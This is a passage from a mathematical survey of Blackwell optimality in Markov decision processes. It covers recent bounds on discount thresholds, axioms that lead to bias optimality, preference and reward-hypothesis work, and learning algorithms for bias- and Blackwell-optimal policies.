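| 2008 | about $1.8\times10^{80}$ |
| 2023 | about $10^{268}$ |
| 2025 | about $4.7\times10^{15}$ |
| 2026 | 946,176 |

### Policies that differ in one state

The last figure comes from an October 2026 paper by Allamigeon and colleagues, who showed that it is enough to compare a policy with those that differ from it in a single state. All the earlier bounds relied on comparing every pair of policies.

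At the threshold, a Blackwell optimal policy π ties with some policy σ that is optimal there but not Blackwell optimal. Each of σ's actions therefore has an advantage of 0 over π at this discount factor. If these advantages were 0 at every discount factor, σ would always have the same value as π and would be Blackwell optimal too. So in some state $s$, σ takes an action $a$ whose advantage $A_\rho(s,a)$ is 0 at the threshold but not at every discount factor. This advantage compares π with the policy that takes $a$ in $s$ and otherwise agrees with π.

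This argument also covers isolated ties like the one at 3/4. The theorem is correct, but the paper's proof does not quite cover such ties because it assumes that a wrong policy is optimal at discount factors just below the threshold.

Comparing policies in this way roughly halves the degree of the polynomials. The value of a policy is a fraction whose denominator has degree $N$. The difference between the values of two unrelated policies involves two such denominators, so its numerator can have degree $2N-1$. An advantage involves only the value of π, so it has only one denominator, and cancelling a factor of ρ leaves a polynomial of degree at most $N-1$.

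The coefficients also become much smaller. Expanding a determinant directly gives up to $N!$ products, most of which cancel. The matrix forest theorem describes what remains, using a graph with an arrow from each state to every state that can follow it, weighted by $M$ times the probability of the move. The coefficient of $\rho^k$ in the denominator is $M^k$ times a weighted count of forests in this graph. A forest consists of $k$ states chosen as end points and one outgoing arrow for every other state, such that following the arrows always leads to an end point. There are $\binom{N}{k}$ sets of end points, and the weights of the forests for each set add up to at most $M^{N-k}$, so the coefficient is at most $M^N\binom{N}{k}$, with no factorial.

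A similar count for the numerators shows that no coefficient of the final polynomial exceeds $2WM^{N-1}\binom{N+1}{\lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor}$. Cauchy's bound then gives

$$\frac{1}{\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}} \;\le\; 4\,W M^{N-1}\binom{N+1}{\lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor}.$$

For $N = 10$, $M = 2$ and $W = 1$, this is $4 \cdot 512 \cdot 462 = 946{,}176$, so γ = 0.999999 is always enough in a model of that size.

Most models need a much lower discount factor than the bound implies. In the investment example, the bound is $12W$ and the true value is $W$. In the taxicab problem, the bound is 393,216, but the optimal policy changes for the last time at γ = 0.789, where $1/\rho$ is about 3.7. An analyst with the resources to map the intervals of optimality, as Smallwood did, can find how high the discount factor must be for a particular model.

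### A long shot worth taking

The factor $M^{N-1}$ is necessary for some models. Allamigeon and colleagues constructed a chain of states numbered 0 to $N-1$. In state 0, the agent can wait for a reward of 0, or accept a reward of $-(2W-1)$ to try to reach the last state. An attempt moves the agent to state 1 with probability $1/M$ and otherwise leaves it in state 0. From each intermediate state, the agent moves one state further with probability $1/M$ and otherwise returns to state 0. The last state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Adding $W-1$ to every reward puts them all between $-W$ and $W$ without changing the threshold.

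A single attempt succeeds with probability $1/M^{N-1}$, and the income then starts after $N-1$ steps. Compared with waiting for ever, one attempt has the advantage

$$\frac{1}{M^{N-1}}\cdot\frac{\gamma^{N-1}}{1-\gamma} - (2W-1) \;=\; \frac{1}{M^{N-1}\,\rho\,(1+\rho)^{N-2}} - (2W-1).$$

Setting this to 0 gives the threshold:

$$\frac{1}{\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}} = (2W-1)\,M^{N-1}(1+\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}})^{N-2} \;\ge\; (2W-1)\,M^{N-1}.$$

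With $N = 10$, $M = 2$ and $W = 1$, each attempt loses 1 and has a 1/512 chance of earning 1 per step forever after. The lower bound on $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ is 512, and its exact value is about 520. An agent with γ = 0.99 will never make an attempt, but an agent who keeps trying eventually succeeds with probability 1 and so has gain 1 instead of 0.

The upper bound for this size of model is about 1,850 times the lower bound. Both grow with $M$ in the same way, and the gap comes mainly from the binomial coefficient, which roughly doubles with each extra state. Allamigeon and colleagues call finding examples that include this factor an important open problem. The best earlier examples grew only like $2^{N/3}$.

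Smaller polynomials will not close the gap. If $2W-1$ is a prime that does not divide $M$, the polynomial for the chain cannot be factored, so no integer polynomial of lower degree has the threshold as a root. The largest coefficient of the chain's polynomial is also close to the general limit. A better upper bound would need more information about where the roots of these particular polynomials can lie, or a method that does not use polynomials.

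### Deterministic models

Without random transitions, $M$ is 1 and the chain example no longer applies. The general bound is still exponential in $N$, but the structure of deterministic models allows a better one. Under a stationary policy, the process follows a path into a loop and stays there. For a loop of length $q$, the value is a fraction with denominator $1-\gamma^q$. An advantage involves at most two loops. Multiplying the advantage by their denominators gives a polynomial in $\gamma$ of degree at most $N$ with no coefficient above $8W$, however many states there are.

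A polynomial with small coefficients can have a root of high multiplicity at 1 only if its degree is large. The rewards 1, −3, 3, −1 have the discounted value $(1-\gamma)^3$, which vanishes to third order at γ = 1. A longer stream can also vanish to third order with no reward above 1 in absolute value. For example, the rewards 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 have the value $(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^2)(1-\gamma^4)$. Borwein, Erdélyi and Kós proved in 1999 that a polynomial of degree $N$ with integer coefficients of at most $H$ in absolute value vanishes at 1 to order at most a constant times $\sqrt{N(1+\log H)}$.

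This limits how many of Veinott's criteria one has to check. The first non-zero coefficient of any advantage must appear by an order of about $\sqrt{N(1+\log W)}$, so every policy optimal at that order is Blackwell optimal. For large deterministic models with modest rewards, this is far below the general cut-off, which grows in proportion to $N$. Gaubert and colleagues found the first version of this result in 2025. The bound does not help when transitions are random, because the coefficients are then exponentially large and the square root becomes proportional to $N$ again.

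The same facts limit the threshold by implying that, for a fixed $W$, $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ is at most $e^{c\sqrt N\log N}$ for some constant $c$. The largest known values grow only like $W e^{c'(N\log N)^{1/3}}$, with another constant $c'$, so the true growth rate is unknown.

Closing this gap requires finding how close to 1 a polynomial's largest root below 1 can be when its coefficients are small integers, which number theorists have not settled. The Blackwell problem leads to this question because any integer polynomial with a root between 0 and 1 can be turned into a deterministic MDP by using its coefficients as the rewards on a loop that the agent can enter or ignore. The value of entering has the same sign as the polynomial, so the Blackwell threshold is the polynomial's largest root below 1.

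Gaubert and colleagues also used a different tool, the Mahler measure. For a root $z$ of an integer polynomial that cannot be factored, this is the size of the leading coefficient times the sizes of all the roots that lie outside the unit circle. Writing μ for this measure and $d$ for the degree, they relied on a theorem that Dubickas published in 1995, by which the distance from $z$ to 1 is more than about

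$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{d\,\log d\,\log\mu}\right)$$

when $d$ is large and $z$ is not a root of unity. Allamigeon and colleagues, who include all three authors of the 2025 paper, found that the theorem as printed lacks a condition, namely that $\log\mu$ is less than $d$. Dubickas had acknowledged this in a later paper.

The printed theorem can fail without the condition. For example, the positive root of $Kx^d = K-1$, with $K$ prime, has Mahler measure $K$ and lies about $1/(Kd)$ from 1, which is closer than the theorem allows when $d$ is fixed and $K$ is large enough. Where the condition fails, the corrected bound uses Liouville's inequality, which always holds and gives a distance of at least $2^{1-d}/\mu$. With random transitions, the corrected bound is always weaker than Cauchy's. For deterministic models, it grows at the same rate as the 2025 version and is the best known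 when $W$ increases with $N$ but not too quickly.

### Thresholds of order n

An agent who only wants the highest gain or bias can often use a lower discount factor. For the highest gain in deterministic models, Zwick and Paterson showed in 1996 that $1/(1-\gamma_{-1})$ is at most $8WN^3$. Gaubert and colleagues gave the first bounds for higher orders, and the 2026 paper improved them to

$$\frac{1}{\rho_n} \le 4W\binom{N+1}{\min\{n+4,\ \lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor\}}$$

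in deterministic models, where $\rho_n$ is the interest rate at the threshold $\gamma_n$. For a fixed order this grows like a power of $N$, not exponentially. With 100 states and $W = 1$, the formula gives:

| Criterion | Upper bound on $1/\rho_n$ |
|---|---|
| Highest gain, $n=-1$ | 666,600 |
| Bias optimality, $n=0$ | 16,331,700 |
| $n=1$ | 316,834,980 |
| Blackwell optimality, general bound | about $8\times10^{29}$ |

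Random transitions remove most of this benefit. In 2025, Gaubert and colleagues could bound $\gamma_n$ for such models only in the unichain case. Allamigeon and colleagues now cover multichain models as well, with the bound

$$\frac{1}{\rho_n} \le 4WM^{N-1}\binom{N+1}{\min\{n+\Lambda+2,\ \lfloor (N+1)/2\rfloor\}} .$$

Each single change of action has a count, which is the number of recurrent classes the process can reach after the change, plus 1 if the state where the action changes is recurrent under the changed policy. Λ is the largest of these counts. The order $n$ affects only the binomial coefficient. The factor $M^{N-1}$ is needed even when $n = -1$, because the impatient agent in the chain example does not reach the highest gain. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, a 2013 paper by Boros and others shows that one state with random transitions is enough to make $1/\rho_{-1}$ exponential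 in the number of states.

### What the bounds mean for computing time

Whether such a large $1/\rho$ is a problem depends on the algorithm. Value iteration applies the optimality equation repeatedly, and each step multiplies the error by γ, so it needs about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps to make the error 2.7 times smaller. At the 2026 bound with $M = 2$, that is nearly a million steps for ten states and about $7\times10^{11}$ for twenty.

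Linear programming avoids this growth because its running time depends on the number of digits in γ. Under the 2026 bound, γ needs only about $N\log(2M) + \log W$ digits. Grand-Clément and Petrik had used their much weaker bound to show that a single linear program finds a Blackwell optimal policy in polynomial time. They put the running time on the order of $N^5K^2Q$ operations, where $K$ is the number of actions per state and $Q$ is the total number of binary digits in the data. O'Sullivan and Veinott's earlier polynomial-time method needs no threshold, but it solves a sequence of linear programs.

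However, the arithmetic must be exact. For thirty states with $M = 2$ and $W = 1$, the bound on $1/\rho_{\mathrm{Bw}}$ is about $6\times10^{17}$. A discount factor that close to 1 rounds to 1 in standard double precision, and the discounted problem then no longer makes sense.

### Two players

The bounds also hold for stochastic games with perfect information. In these games, two players have opposed interests, and only one of them chooses the action in each state. Thomas Liggett and Steven Lippman proved in 1969 that both players have optimal stationary policies that do not randomize, and their proof implies that a Blackwell threshold exists.

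Allamigeon and colleagues extend their bounds by fixing one player's policy, which leaves the other player with an ordinary MDP that has the same $N$, $W$ and $M$. Suppose two policies are optimal against each other at some discount factor above the bound. Each is then discount-optimal in the MDP that the other creates, and both MDPs have thresholds below that discount factor. Each policy therefore remains a best reply to the other for all γ close enough to 1, so the pair is Blackwell optimal. The same reasoning works for every order $n$.

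For games, the reduction to discounting does not give a polynomial-time algorithm, because nobody has found a reasonably sized linear program for discounted games. The known methods take time that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Gurvich and Miltersen used their threshold to show that average-reward games, discounted games and simple stochastic games are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, so a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these classes would give one for the other two. In a simple stochastic game, one player tries to steer a token to a target, the other tries to prevent it, and chance decides some of the moves.

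Grand-Clément and Petrik also extended their bound to sa-rectangular robust MDPs in which the sets of probabilities are polyhedra around an estimate.

If both players move at the same time, the threshold can be far closer to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite a 2011 manuscript by Miltersen in which $1/\rho_{-1}$ is doubly exponential in the number of states. Writing down a sufficient discount factor can then take exponentially many digits.

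## 2017–2024: Axioms that lead to bias optimality

Discounting with γ near 1 leads to bias optimality, but an agent who refuses to discount needs another reason to accept it. Ranking policies by average reward or by overtaking also treats all times alike. *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes* (Jonsson, 2022), the revised version of the 2020 paper, instead starts from conditions that an agent's preferences should meet to be reasonable and derives which policies can then be optimal.

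The preferences concern bounded streams of expected rewards, $u = (u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots)$. The notation $u \succsim v$ means that the agent considers $u$ at least as good as $v$, and $u \sim v$ means that each is at least as good as the other. The relation must be transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. Using expected rewards excludes risk aversion, because an agent who prefers more to less must prefer a coin toss between 1 and 4, which has an expected reward of 2.5, to a certain 2.

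### Five conditions on preferences

Write $(c, u)$ for the stream that starts with the reward $c$ and continues with $u$ one step late.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| More is better | If $u$ is never below $v$ and is above it at some time, $u$ is strictly better. |
| Timing is irrelevant | Swapping the rewards of two times makes no difference. |
| Truncation | Replace all rewards after the first $n$ with 0 in both streams. If $u$ is then strictly better for every large enough $n$, the full stream $u$ is at least as good as $v$. |
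| Stationarity | $(c,u) \succsim (c,v)$ exactly when $u \succsim v$. |
| Common addition | If $u \succsim v$, then $u + w \succsim v + w$ for every stream $w$. |

If the rewards belong to successive generations, the timing condition treats those generations equally. Stationarity comes from Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 work on choice over time. Common addition is more contentious than it looks because it makes the ranking depend only on the differences between two streams, so a gain of 1 counts the same for a generation that has 0 as for one that has 100.

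Three of the conditions determine every comparison between streams that differ at finitely many times. The timing condition gives $(0, b, 0, \dots) \sim (b, 0, 0, \dots)$, and adding $(a, 0, 0, \dots)$ to both sides gives $(a, b, 0, \dots) \sim (a+b, 0, 0, \dots)$. Every reward can be moved to time 0 this way, and since more is better, the stream with the higher total is preferred.

Bias, overtaking and average overtaking comparisons all satisfy the five axioms. Blackwell optimality does not, because in the four-choice example it ranks (b) above (c), although the two differ only in timing. The axioms therefore cannot lead to any criterion finer than bias optimality.

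### Comparing a stream with its own delay

In the borrowing model, the conditions imply that doing nothing cannot be optimal, even though it has the highest gain. Always borrowing one unit and repaying it at the next step produces the stream $w = (1, -1, 1, -1, \dots)$. Suppose doing nothing were optimal, so that $0 \succsim w$, where 0 is the stream of zeros. Since $w + (0,w) = (1, 0, 0, \dots)$, adding $(0,w)$ to both sides gives $(0,w) \succsim (1,0,0,\dots)$. Stationarity gives $0 \succsim (0,w)$. Together these imply $0 \succsim (1,0,0,\dots)$, which contradicts "more is better".

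Jonsson's first theorem generalizes this. In a finite MDP, if a policy is optimal among stationary policies under a preference that satisfies the five conditions, it is also average overtaking optimal among them, and therefore bias optimal.

The proof turns the comparison of two streams into a comparison of one stream with its own delay. Let $\sigma_t$ be the lead of $u$ over $v$ in total reward at time $t$. The difference between the two rewards at any time is the change in the lead, so

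$$u - v = \sigma - (0, \sigma).$$

If the gains are equal, the leads are bounded. Common addition then implies that $u \succsim v$ exactly when $\sigma \succsim (0, \sigma)$. It remains to show that a stream is at least as good as the same stream with a 0 added in front only if the stream's average is nonnegative.

Suppose the stream $x = (a, b, a, b, \dots)$ satisfies $x \succsim (c, x)$. Stationarity gives $(c,x) \succsim (c,c,x)$, and hence $x \succsim (c,c,x)$. These two streams differ only in their first two rewards, which are $a, b$ and $c, c$. The stream with the higher total is preferred, so $a + b \ge 2c$, and $c$ is at most the average of $x$. Setting $c = 0$ gives the claim.

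The leads between two stationary policies with equal gain need not be exactly periodic, because they can contain a part that converges. The truncation condition handles this case. Suppose $x \succsim (c,x)$ for some $c$ above the average of $x$, and pick a number $b$ between the average and $c$. Applying stationarity $N$ times shows that $x$ is at least as good as $N$ rewards of $c$ followed by $x$. Compare $x$ with $N$ rewards of $b$ followed by $x$. At any later time, the delayed stream leads by $Nb$ minus the sum of the last $N$ rewards of $x$. If $N$ is large enough, this lead is always positive, so by truncation the delayed stream is at least as good as $x$. Raising $b$ to $c$ makes it strictly better, which is a contradiction.

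This argument works only if every long stretch of $x$ has nearly the same average. A version of it first appeared in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018), which also gives a stream that fails this condition: one 0 and one 1, then two 0s and two 1s, then three of each, and so on. Its average is 1/2, but it contains arbitrarily long runs of 0s. Stationary policies in finite MDPs never produce such a stream.

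If the gains differ, the higher-gain stream's lead in total reward grows without bound. That stream would therefore still be ahead at all sufficiently long horizons if its first reward were reduced by 1. By truncation, the reduced stream is at least as good as the other, so the original stream is strictly better.

Jonsson shows that the theorem fails if any one of four conditions is dropped, but could not determine whether truncation is necessary. An agent who checks the total only after an even number of steps violates only stationarity. This agent prefers the stream $c, 2, 0, 2, \dots$ to $2, 0, 2, 0, \dots$ for any positive $c$, because its total is ahead by $c$ at every check. An agent who adds up the cubes of the rewards violates only common addition. This agent prefers $(3, 0, 0, \dots)$ to $(2, 2, 0, \dots)$, because 27 is more than 16. Adding 1 to the second reward in both streams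 changes the sums to 28 and 35, which reverses the preference.

The theorem describes what an optimal policy must be like but does not guarantee that one exists. The overtaking criterion satisfies all five conditions, but the alternating example can have no overtaking optimal policy.

### The price of a delay

To guarantee an optimal policy, a preference has to rank more pairs of streams. Jonsson's first solution requires it to rank any two streams that stationary policies can generate, and adds a continuity condition to settle ties. If $u$ is at least as good as $v$ whenever $u$ receives any extra reward at time 0, however small, then $u$ is at least as good as $v$ without the extra. The preference must then agree with average overtaking on all streams that stationary policies can generate. Jonsson admits adding the two conditions out of necessity, not for any normative or economic reason.

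The second solution has a better motivation. Jonsson and Voorneveld asked how much an agent should receive for accepting a one-step delay of a whole stream. Their compensation principle puts the price at the stream's average $\bar u$, if it has one:

$$(\bar u, u) \sim u .$$

This is obvious for a constant stream, since the two sides are identical. The stream $2, 0, 2, 0, \dots$ has average 1, so a reward of 1 exactly makes up for delaying it. In the alternating example, taking $c$ delays this stream in return for $c$. The agent is therefore indifferent at $c = 1$ and, since more is better, takes 2 when $c < 1$ and $c$ when $c > 1$.

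Jonsson and Voorneveld wrote about generations. Under their compensation principle, delaying the stream $x = (1, 0, 1, 0, \dots)$ by one period, to $(0, x) = (0, 1, 0, 1, \dots)$, lowers its value by exactly 1/2. In an old dispute over these streams, some economists wanted to treat them as equally good. But if $x \sim (0,x)$, stationarity gives $(0,x) \sim (0,0,x)$, and so $x \sim (0,0,x)$. This violates "more is better", because $x$ is higher at time 0 and equal at every other time.

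Discounting gives the same loss from delay. A one-step delay reduces the value of a stream from $v_\gamma$ to $\gamma v_\gamma$, and the difference, $(1-\gamma)v_\gamma$, tends to the stream's average reward as γ goes to 1.

Together with "more is better" and common addition, the compensation principle is enough to determine the whole ranking. Since $(\bar\sigma, \sigma) \sim \sigma$, comparing $\sigma$ with $(0,\sigma)$ amounts to comparing $\bar\sigma$ with 0 at time 0. Jonsson and Voorneveld proved this for pairs of streams whose difference is eventually periodic or has a finite sum. Jonsson extended it to all pairs that come from stationary policies in finite MDPs. For these streams, the familiar criteria compare as follows:

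| Condition | Highest gain | Overtaking | Bias | Discounting at a fixed γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More is better | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Timing is irrelevant | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Truncation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stationarity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Common addition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Compensation | yes | no | yes | no |

The compensation principle arguably comes too close to assuming the conclusion. The five original conditions already imply that no payment other than the average can be exactly right for these streams. The principle adds that some payment is exactly right. A supporter of overtaking can deny this and hold that the two alternating streams are not comparable for any $c$ between 0 and 2. The axioms do not refute that position, but it leaves the agent without an optimal policy.

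### Streams that no explicit rule can rank

Jonsson left open whether the first theorem still holds in finite MDPs when nonstationary policies are also allowed. It fails in infinite models, because the bias comparison satisfies the conditions but can select a policy that is not average overtaking optimal. Still, in any discrete-time MDP, an average overtaking optimal policy is optimal under every preference that satisfies "more is better", common addition and a version of the compensation principle for streams without an average.

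Luc Lauwers showed in 2010 that no explicit definition can satisfy "more is better" and the timing condition and also rank every pair of sequences of 0s and 1s. Svensson had proved in 1980 that complete rankings do exist, but Jonsson and Voorneveld report that Zame and Lauwers showed any proof of this needs the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that says certain objects exist without constructing them.

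The bias comparison has gaps of this kind. For example, one stream has as its running total the earlier sequence, which is 1 except for zeros from time $k!$ up to $2k!$. As the discount factor approaches 1, the stream's discounted value oscillates between about 3/4 and 1, so the bias comparison cannot rank it against a single reward of 0.9.

The alternative is to keep a complete ranking and weaken "more is better". Nakamura (2026), in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions*, requires a strict preference only if one stream exceeds the other by at least some fixed amount at every time. This condition, together with completeness, continuity and weak forms of the other conditions, implies that all bounded streams with a long-run average are ranked by that average.

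Nakamura's continuity condition treats two streams as close if they differ little at every time. The bias comparison violates this condition, because a reward of ε at every step is better than a single reward of 1 whenever ε is positive, but worse when ε = 0. Choosing between gain and bias therefore means deciding whether it is worse to ignore a single reward or to let an arbitrarily small change at every step reverse a preference.

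### Eventual preference and the reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the same issue arises in work on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that one can think of all goals as maximizing expected cumulative reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) looked for the exact conditions under which it holds. They start from preferences over finite histories of observations and actions, and lotteries over them. The four standard axioms of expected utility and a fifth about delay guarantee that a reward and a discount factor for each step represent these preferences. Without discounting, the fifth axiom requires that an agent who must put an extra step before one of two equally likely histories not care which one it delays.

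These axioms cover only finite histories. For endless processes, Bowling and colleagues also assume that one policy is at least as good as another if the agent weakly prefers the first policy's histories at every horizon from some point on. For undiscounted rewards, this is the strong form of overtaking. They acknowledge that there are other ways to handle infinite sequences.

Their appendix on average reward proves that a policy with a higher gain, or with the same gain and a higher bias, eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. The second result defines bias as an ordinary limit of total rewards minus the gain, which excludes many periodic processes. The alternating example has no such limit, and for $c$ between 0 and 2 the rule does not rank the two choices.

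The appendix makes no claim about policies with equal gain and bias, and there the rule can contradict Blackwell optimality. Suppose an agent can do nothing, or pay 3 now, receive 4 at the next step and then owe 1, which falls due with probability 1/2 at each later step. The expected totals of this deal are $-3, 1, 1/2, 1/4, \dots$, so it is ahead of doing nothing at every step after the first, and the rule strictly prefers it. But its discounted value is

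$$(1-\gamma)\left(-3 + \frac{2\gamma}{2-\gamma}\right),$$

which is negative for every γ below 1. Doing nothing is Blackwell optimal, while bias optimality treats the two as equal.

The rule uses only the sign of the lead at each horizon. The expected-utility axioms also determine the size of each lead, up to a common scale, so one could average the leads as Veinott did and rank the alternating streams too.

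### Learning rewards from human choices

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, build the bias comparison into their definition of a human preference. They study how to infer what a person wants from choices between short stretches of behaviour. A reward function $r$ expresses the person's preferences if, for any two lotteries $\ell$ and $\ell'$ over infinite sequences of states and actions, the person weakly prefers $\ell$ exactly when

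$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\big(v_{\ell,\gamma} - v_{\ell',\gamma}\big) \ge 0,$$

where $v_{\ell,\gamma}$ is the expected discounted reward of $\ell$.

Comparing gains would not work here. Marklund and Van Roy assume that a person judges a short stretch by imagining how it continues, and that the imagined process has the same long-run state frequencies from every starting state. All continuations then have the same gain $g$, so an agent who cares only about gain would be indifferent between all stretches. The bias comparison instead gives a stretch of $T$ steps that ends in state $s_T$ the score

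$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(r(s_t,a_t) - g\big) + y_0(s_T),$$

where $y_0$ is the bias under the imagined future.

This separates what the person wants from what the person believes. Suppose someone watches a robot look for treasure on a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving at the left edge re-enters at the right. They may then prefer that the robot move left, but the mistake affects only $y_0$ and the constant $g$. Subtracting a constant from every reward does not change how infinite lotteries compare. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if a reward function, together with a value for each final state, explains the person's choices in this way, then the reward function also expresses their preferences over infinite lotteries.

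They assume that some reward function expresses those preferences. Jonsson's conditions could justify comparing biases once the rewards are known, but not the assumption that such a reward function exists. Under the definition, a person is also indifferent to pure delay. If the robot should reach the treasure quickly, the reward function must include a penalty for each step, as it does in their example.

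For stationary policies in finite MDPs, the limit in the definition always exists or is infinite, so every pair has a ranking. Marklund and Van Roy consider only lotteries with long-run state frequencies, to avoid difficulties with others. This restriction is not quite enough to guarantee a ranking, because rewards also depend on actions. In a one-state MDP with two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, the state frequency is always 1, yet the definition does not rank the policy that switches actions at times $k!$ and $2k!$ against a constant reward of 7/8 per step.

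Requiring actions to have long-run frequencies as well would guarantee that the gain exists, but not the bias. The stream whose running total drops to 0 between $k!$ and $2k!$ has non-zero rewards so rarely that all frequencies exist, but its discounted value still has no limit. The definition therefore does not rank it above receiving nothing, although it is worth about 3/4 or more whenever γ is close to 1. Replacing the limit with a lower limit, as in Veinott's definition, would fix this particular problem.

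## 2019–2026: Learning bias-optimal and Blackwell optimal policies from experience

Exact algorithms for these criteria start from known transition probabilities and rewards, but a reinforcement learner has to estimate both from experience, with some error. Bias matters only between policies with exactly equal gain, and $y_1$ only between policies with exactly equal gain and bias, so an estimation error of any size can break the tie.

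Victor Boone and Adrienne Tuynman give a small example in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*. In state 1, an agent can stay for a reward of 2 or move to state 2 for nothing. In state 2, it can stay for 2 or move to state 1 for 3. Three policies have the highest gain:

| Policy | Gain | Bias from states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settle in state 1 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Stay in either state | 2 | 0, 0 |
| Settle in state 2 | 2 | −2, 0 |

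Settling in state 1 is the only bias-optimal policy. In slides for a 2026 talk, Boone and Tuynman add estimates that a learner might have: 2.81 instead of 3, and 2.1 and 1.96 for the two rewards for staying. If 2.1 is the estimate for state 2, settling there has the highest gain in the estimated model, so every criterion from average reward to Blackwell optimality selects it, although it has the lowest bias of the three in the true model. If 2.1 is the estimate for state 1, the learner chooses correctly, but only by luck. If the noise is symmetric and the learner has seen both rewards equally often, the chance of choosing the wrong state is still one half after a million observations.

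The Blackwell threshold is just as unstable. In the true model it is 0, because settling in state 1 is optimal at every discount factor. If the reward for staying in state 2 were 2.001, settling there would be Blackwell optimal and the threshold would rise to about 0.9995. A learner therefore cannot rely on the threshold of its estimated model.

### Discount factors that are too low or too high

A fixed discount factor makes the learner less sensitive to such errors. With the misleading estimates above, γ = 0.8 still gives the right policy. But a fixed γ can be too low for the true model. In *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Denis (2019) showed this for agents with a distant goal.

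In Denis's example, an agent can stay put for a small reward ε per step, or walk $H$ steps without reward to a state that pays 1 per step forever. Staying is better exactly when $\varepsilon > \gamma^H$. For ε = 0.01, walking is better only if γ is above 0.955 when $H = 100$, and above 0.995 when $H = 1{,}000$. A learner who knows the distance and both rewards can choose a high enough γ. A learner who knows only two of the three cannot, because for every γ, some model consistent with those two values has a discount-optimal policy without the highest gain.

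To measure the harm, Denis defined Blackwell regret as the value of a Blackwell optimal policy minus that of the learned policy, averaged over starting states. Both values use the learner's γ or γ\*, whichever is higher, where γ\* is the discount factor from which the Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal. This regret can be 0 even if the learner's γ is below γ\*, contrary to Denis's claim that it is then always positive, because the best policy changes at γ\* and the old and new policies can tie there. They tie in the walking example, so an agent who stays forever for 0.01 per step, instead of walking to a reward of 1 per step, has a Blackwell regret of 0. Comparing the policies at any higher discount factor would have avoided this.

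Denis also tested delayed Q-learning, an algorithm that with high probability finds a policy whose value is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With γ less than $10^{-10}$ above γ\* and a tolerance of 0.05, all five runs ended in the low-reward state after about 26 billion steps each. With γ = 0.85, about 0.003 above γ\*, and a tolerance of 0.1, all five found the Blackwell optimal policy after about 100 billion steps. However, the two policies' measured values differed by only about 0.0025 in the successful runs, a fortieth of the tolerance, so either policy would have satisfied the algorithm's guarantee.

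Gain alone cannot always distinguish between policies. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method*, illustrate this with an example from Puterman's textbook. In state 1, an agent can receive 5 and then move to state 2 with probability 1/2, or receive 10 and move there for certain. In state 2, it receives −1 per step forever. Every policy has a gain of −1, but always choosing 5 has a bias of 12 from state 1, compared with 11 for choosing 10, and is better under discounting when γ is above 10/11.

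As γ approaches 1, the two discounted values still differ by about 1, but both contain the term $-1/(1-\gamma)$, whose magnitude grows without limit. A computer that stores a fixed number of digits eventually loses the difference, and discounting then becomes as underselective as the average reward. In single precision, which stores about seven digits, this happens when $1-\gamma$ is around $6\times10^{-8}$. Differences at order 1 disappear much earlier, at γ of about 0.9998, because they shrink in proportion to $1-\gamma$ while the common term grows. For a learner, estimation errors usually matter more than rounding. If its values are accurate to 0.1 per cent, it loses a difference of 1 at γ = 0.999, where the common term is −1,000.

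### Learning the gain and the bias separately

The common term disappears if the learner estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it from every reward before discounting. Schneckenreither (2020) developed such a method in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. As γ goes to 1, the adjusted value of a policy tends to its bias.

In one example, an agent repeatedly chooses between loop A, which gives rewards of 2 and then 0, and loop B, which gives 0 and then 2. The average reward is 1 either way, but always taking A has a bias of 1/2 and always taking B has a bias of −1/2. With γ = 0.999, the program learned to prefer A in fewer than 10,000 iterations. The remaining choice was whether to take B once before returning to A, which delays a reward but does not change the total. The learned values were 0.493 for A and 0.492 for B, while the exact values are about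 0.500 and 0.498, so the learning error was larger than the difference between the choices. The program therefore breaks near-ties with a second set of values learned at γ = 0.8, which were 0.555 for A and 0.145 for B.

A low second discount factor makes differences in timing easier to see, but it can also rank policies wrongly. Suppose an agent can do nothing or collect the rewards −0.9, 1.9 and −1. Both options total 0, but collecting the rewards has a discounted value of $(1-\gamma)(\gamma-0.9)$, which is positive for γ between 0.9 and 1 and negative at γ = 0.8. Collecting them is therefore Blackwell optimal, but doing nothing ranks higher at γ = 0.8. Schneckenreither claims only that the method finds "near-Blackwell-optimal" policies in general, and Blackwell optimal ones if the user configures it for the particular MDP. The method found the optimal policy in all three test problems,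 including one about admitting customers to a queue, while standard discounted learning did not.

Dewanto and Gallagher developed a policy gradient method without a discount factor. Policy gradient methods repeatedly adjust the parameters of a randomized policy in the direction that raises its estimated value. Theirs first raises the gain. Once the gain seems to have converged, it switches to raising the bias, with a logarithmic penalty that keeps the policy in the gain-optimal region.

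The difficulty is estimating the gradient of the bias from samples. The method splits this gradient into two parts, one for the steps before the process reaches its long-run state frequencies and one for the steps after. The early steps of each run provide the first part. A single late state is enough for the second, but the calculation needs the values of order 1, as in the exact algorithms. The method assumes a unichain and aperiodic model, and like other policy gradient methods it can get stuck at a local maximum. The authors know of only one earlier learning method for bias optimality, a 1996 algorithm by Sridhar Mahadevan, which is not guaranteed to converge.

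### Recommending the right policy without certainty

Both methods treat two estimates as equal when they differ by less than a tolerance, which must be large enough to preserve real ties but small enough to detect real differences. Boone and Tuynman solved this by letting the tolerance shrink at a suitable rate.

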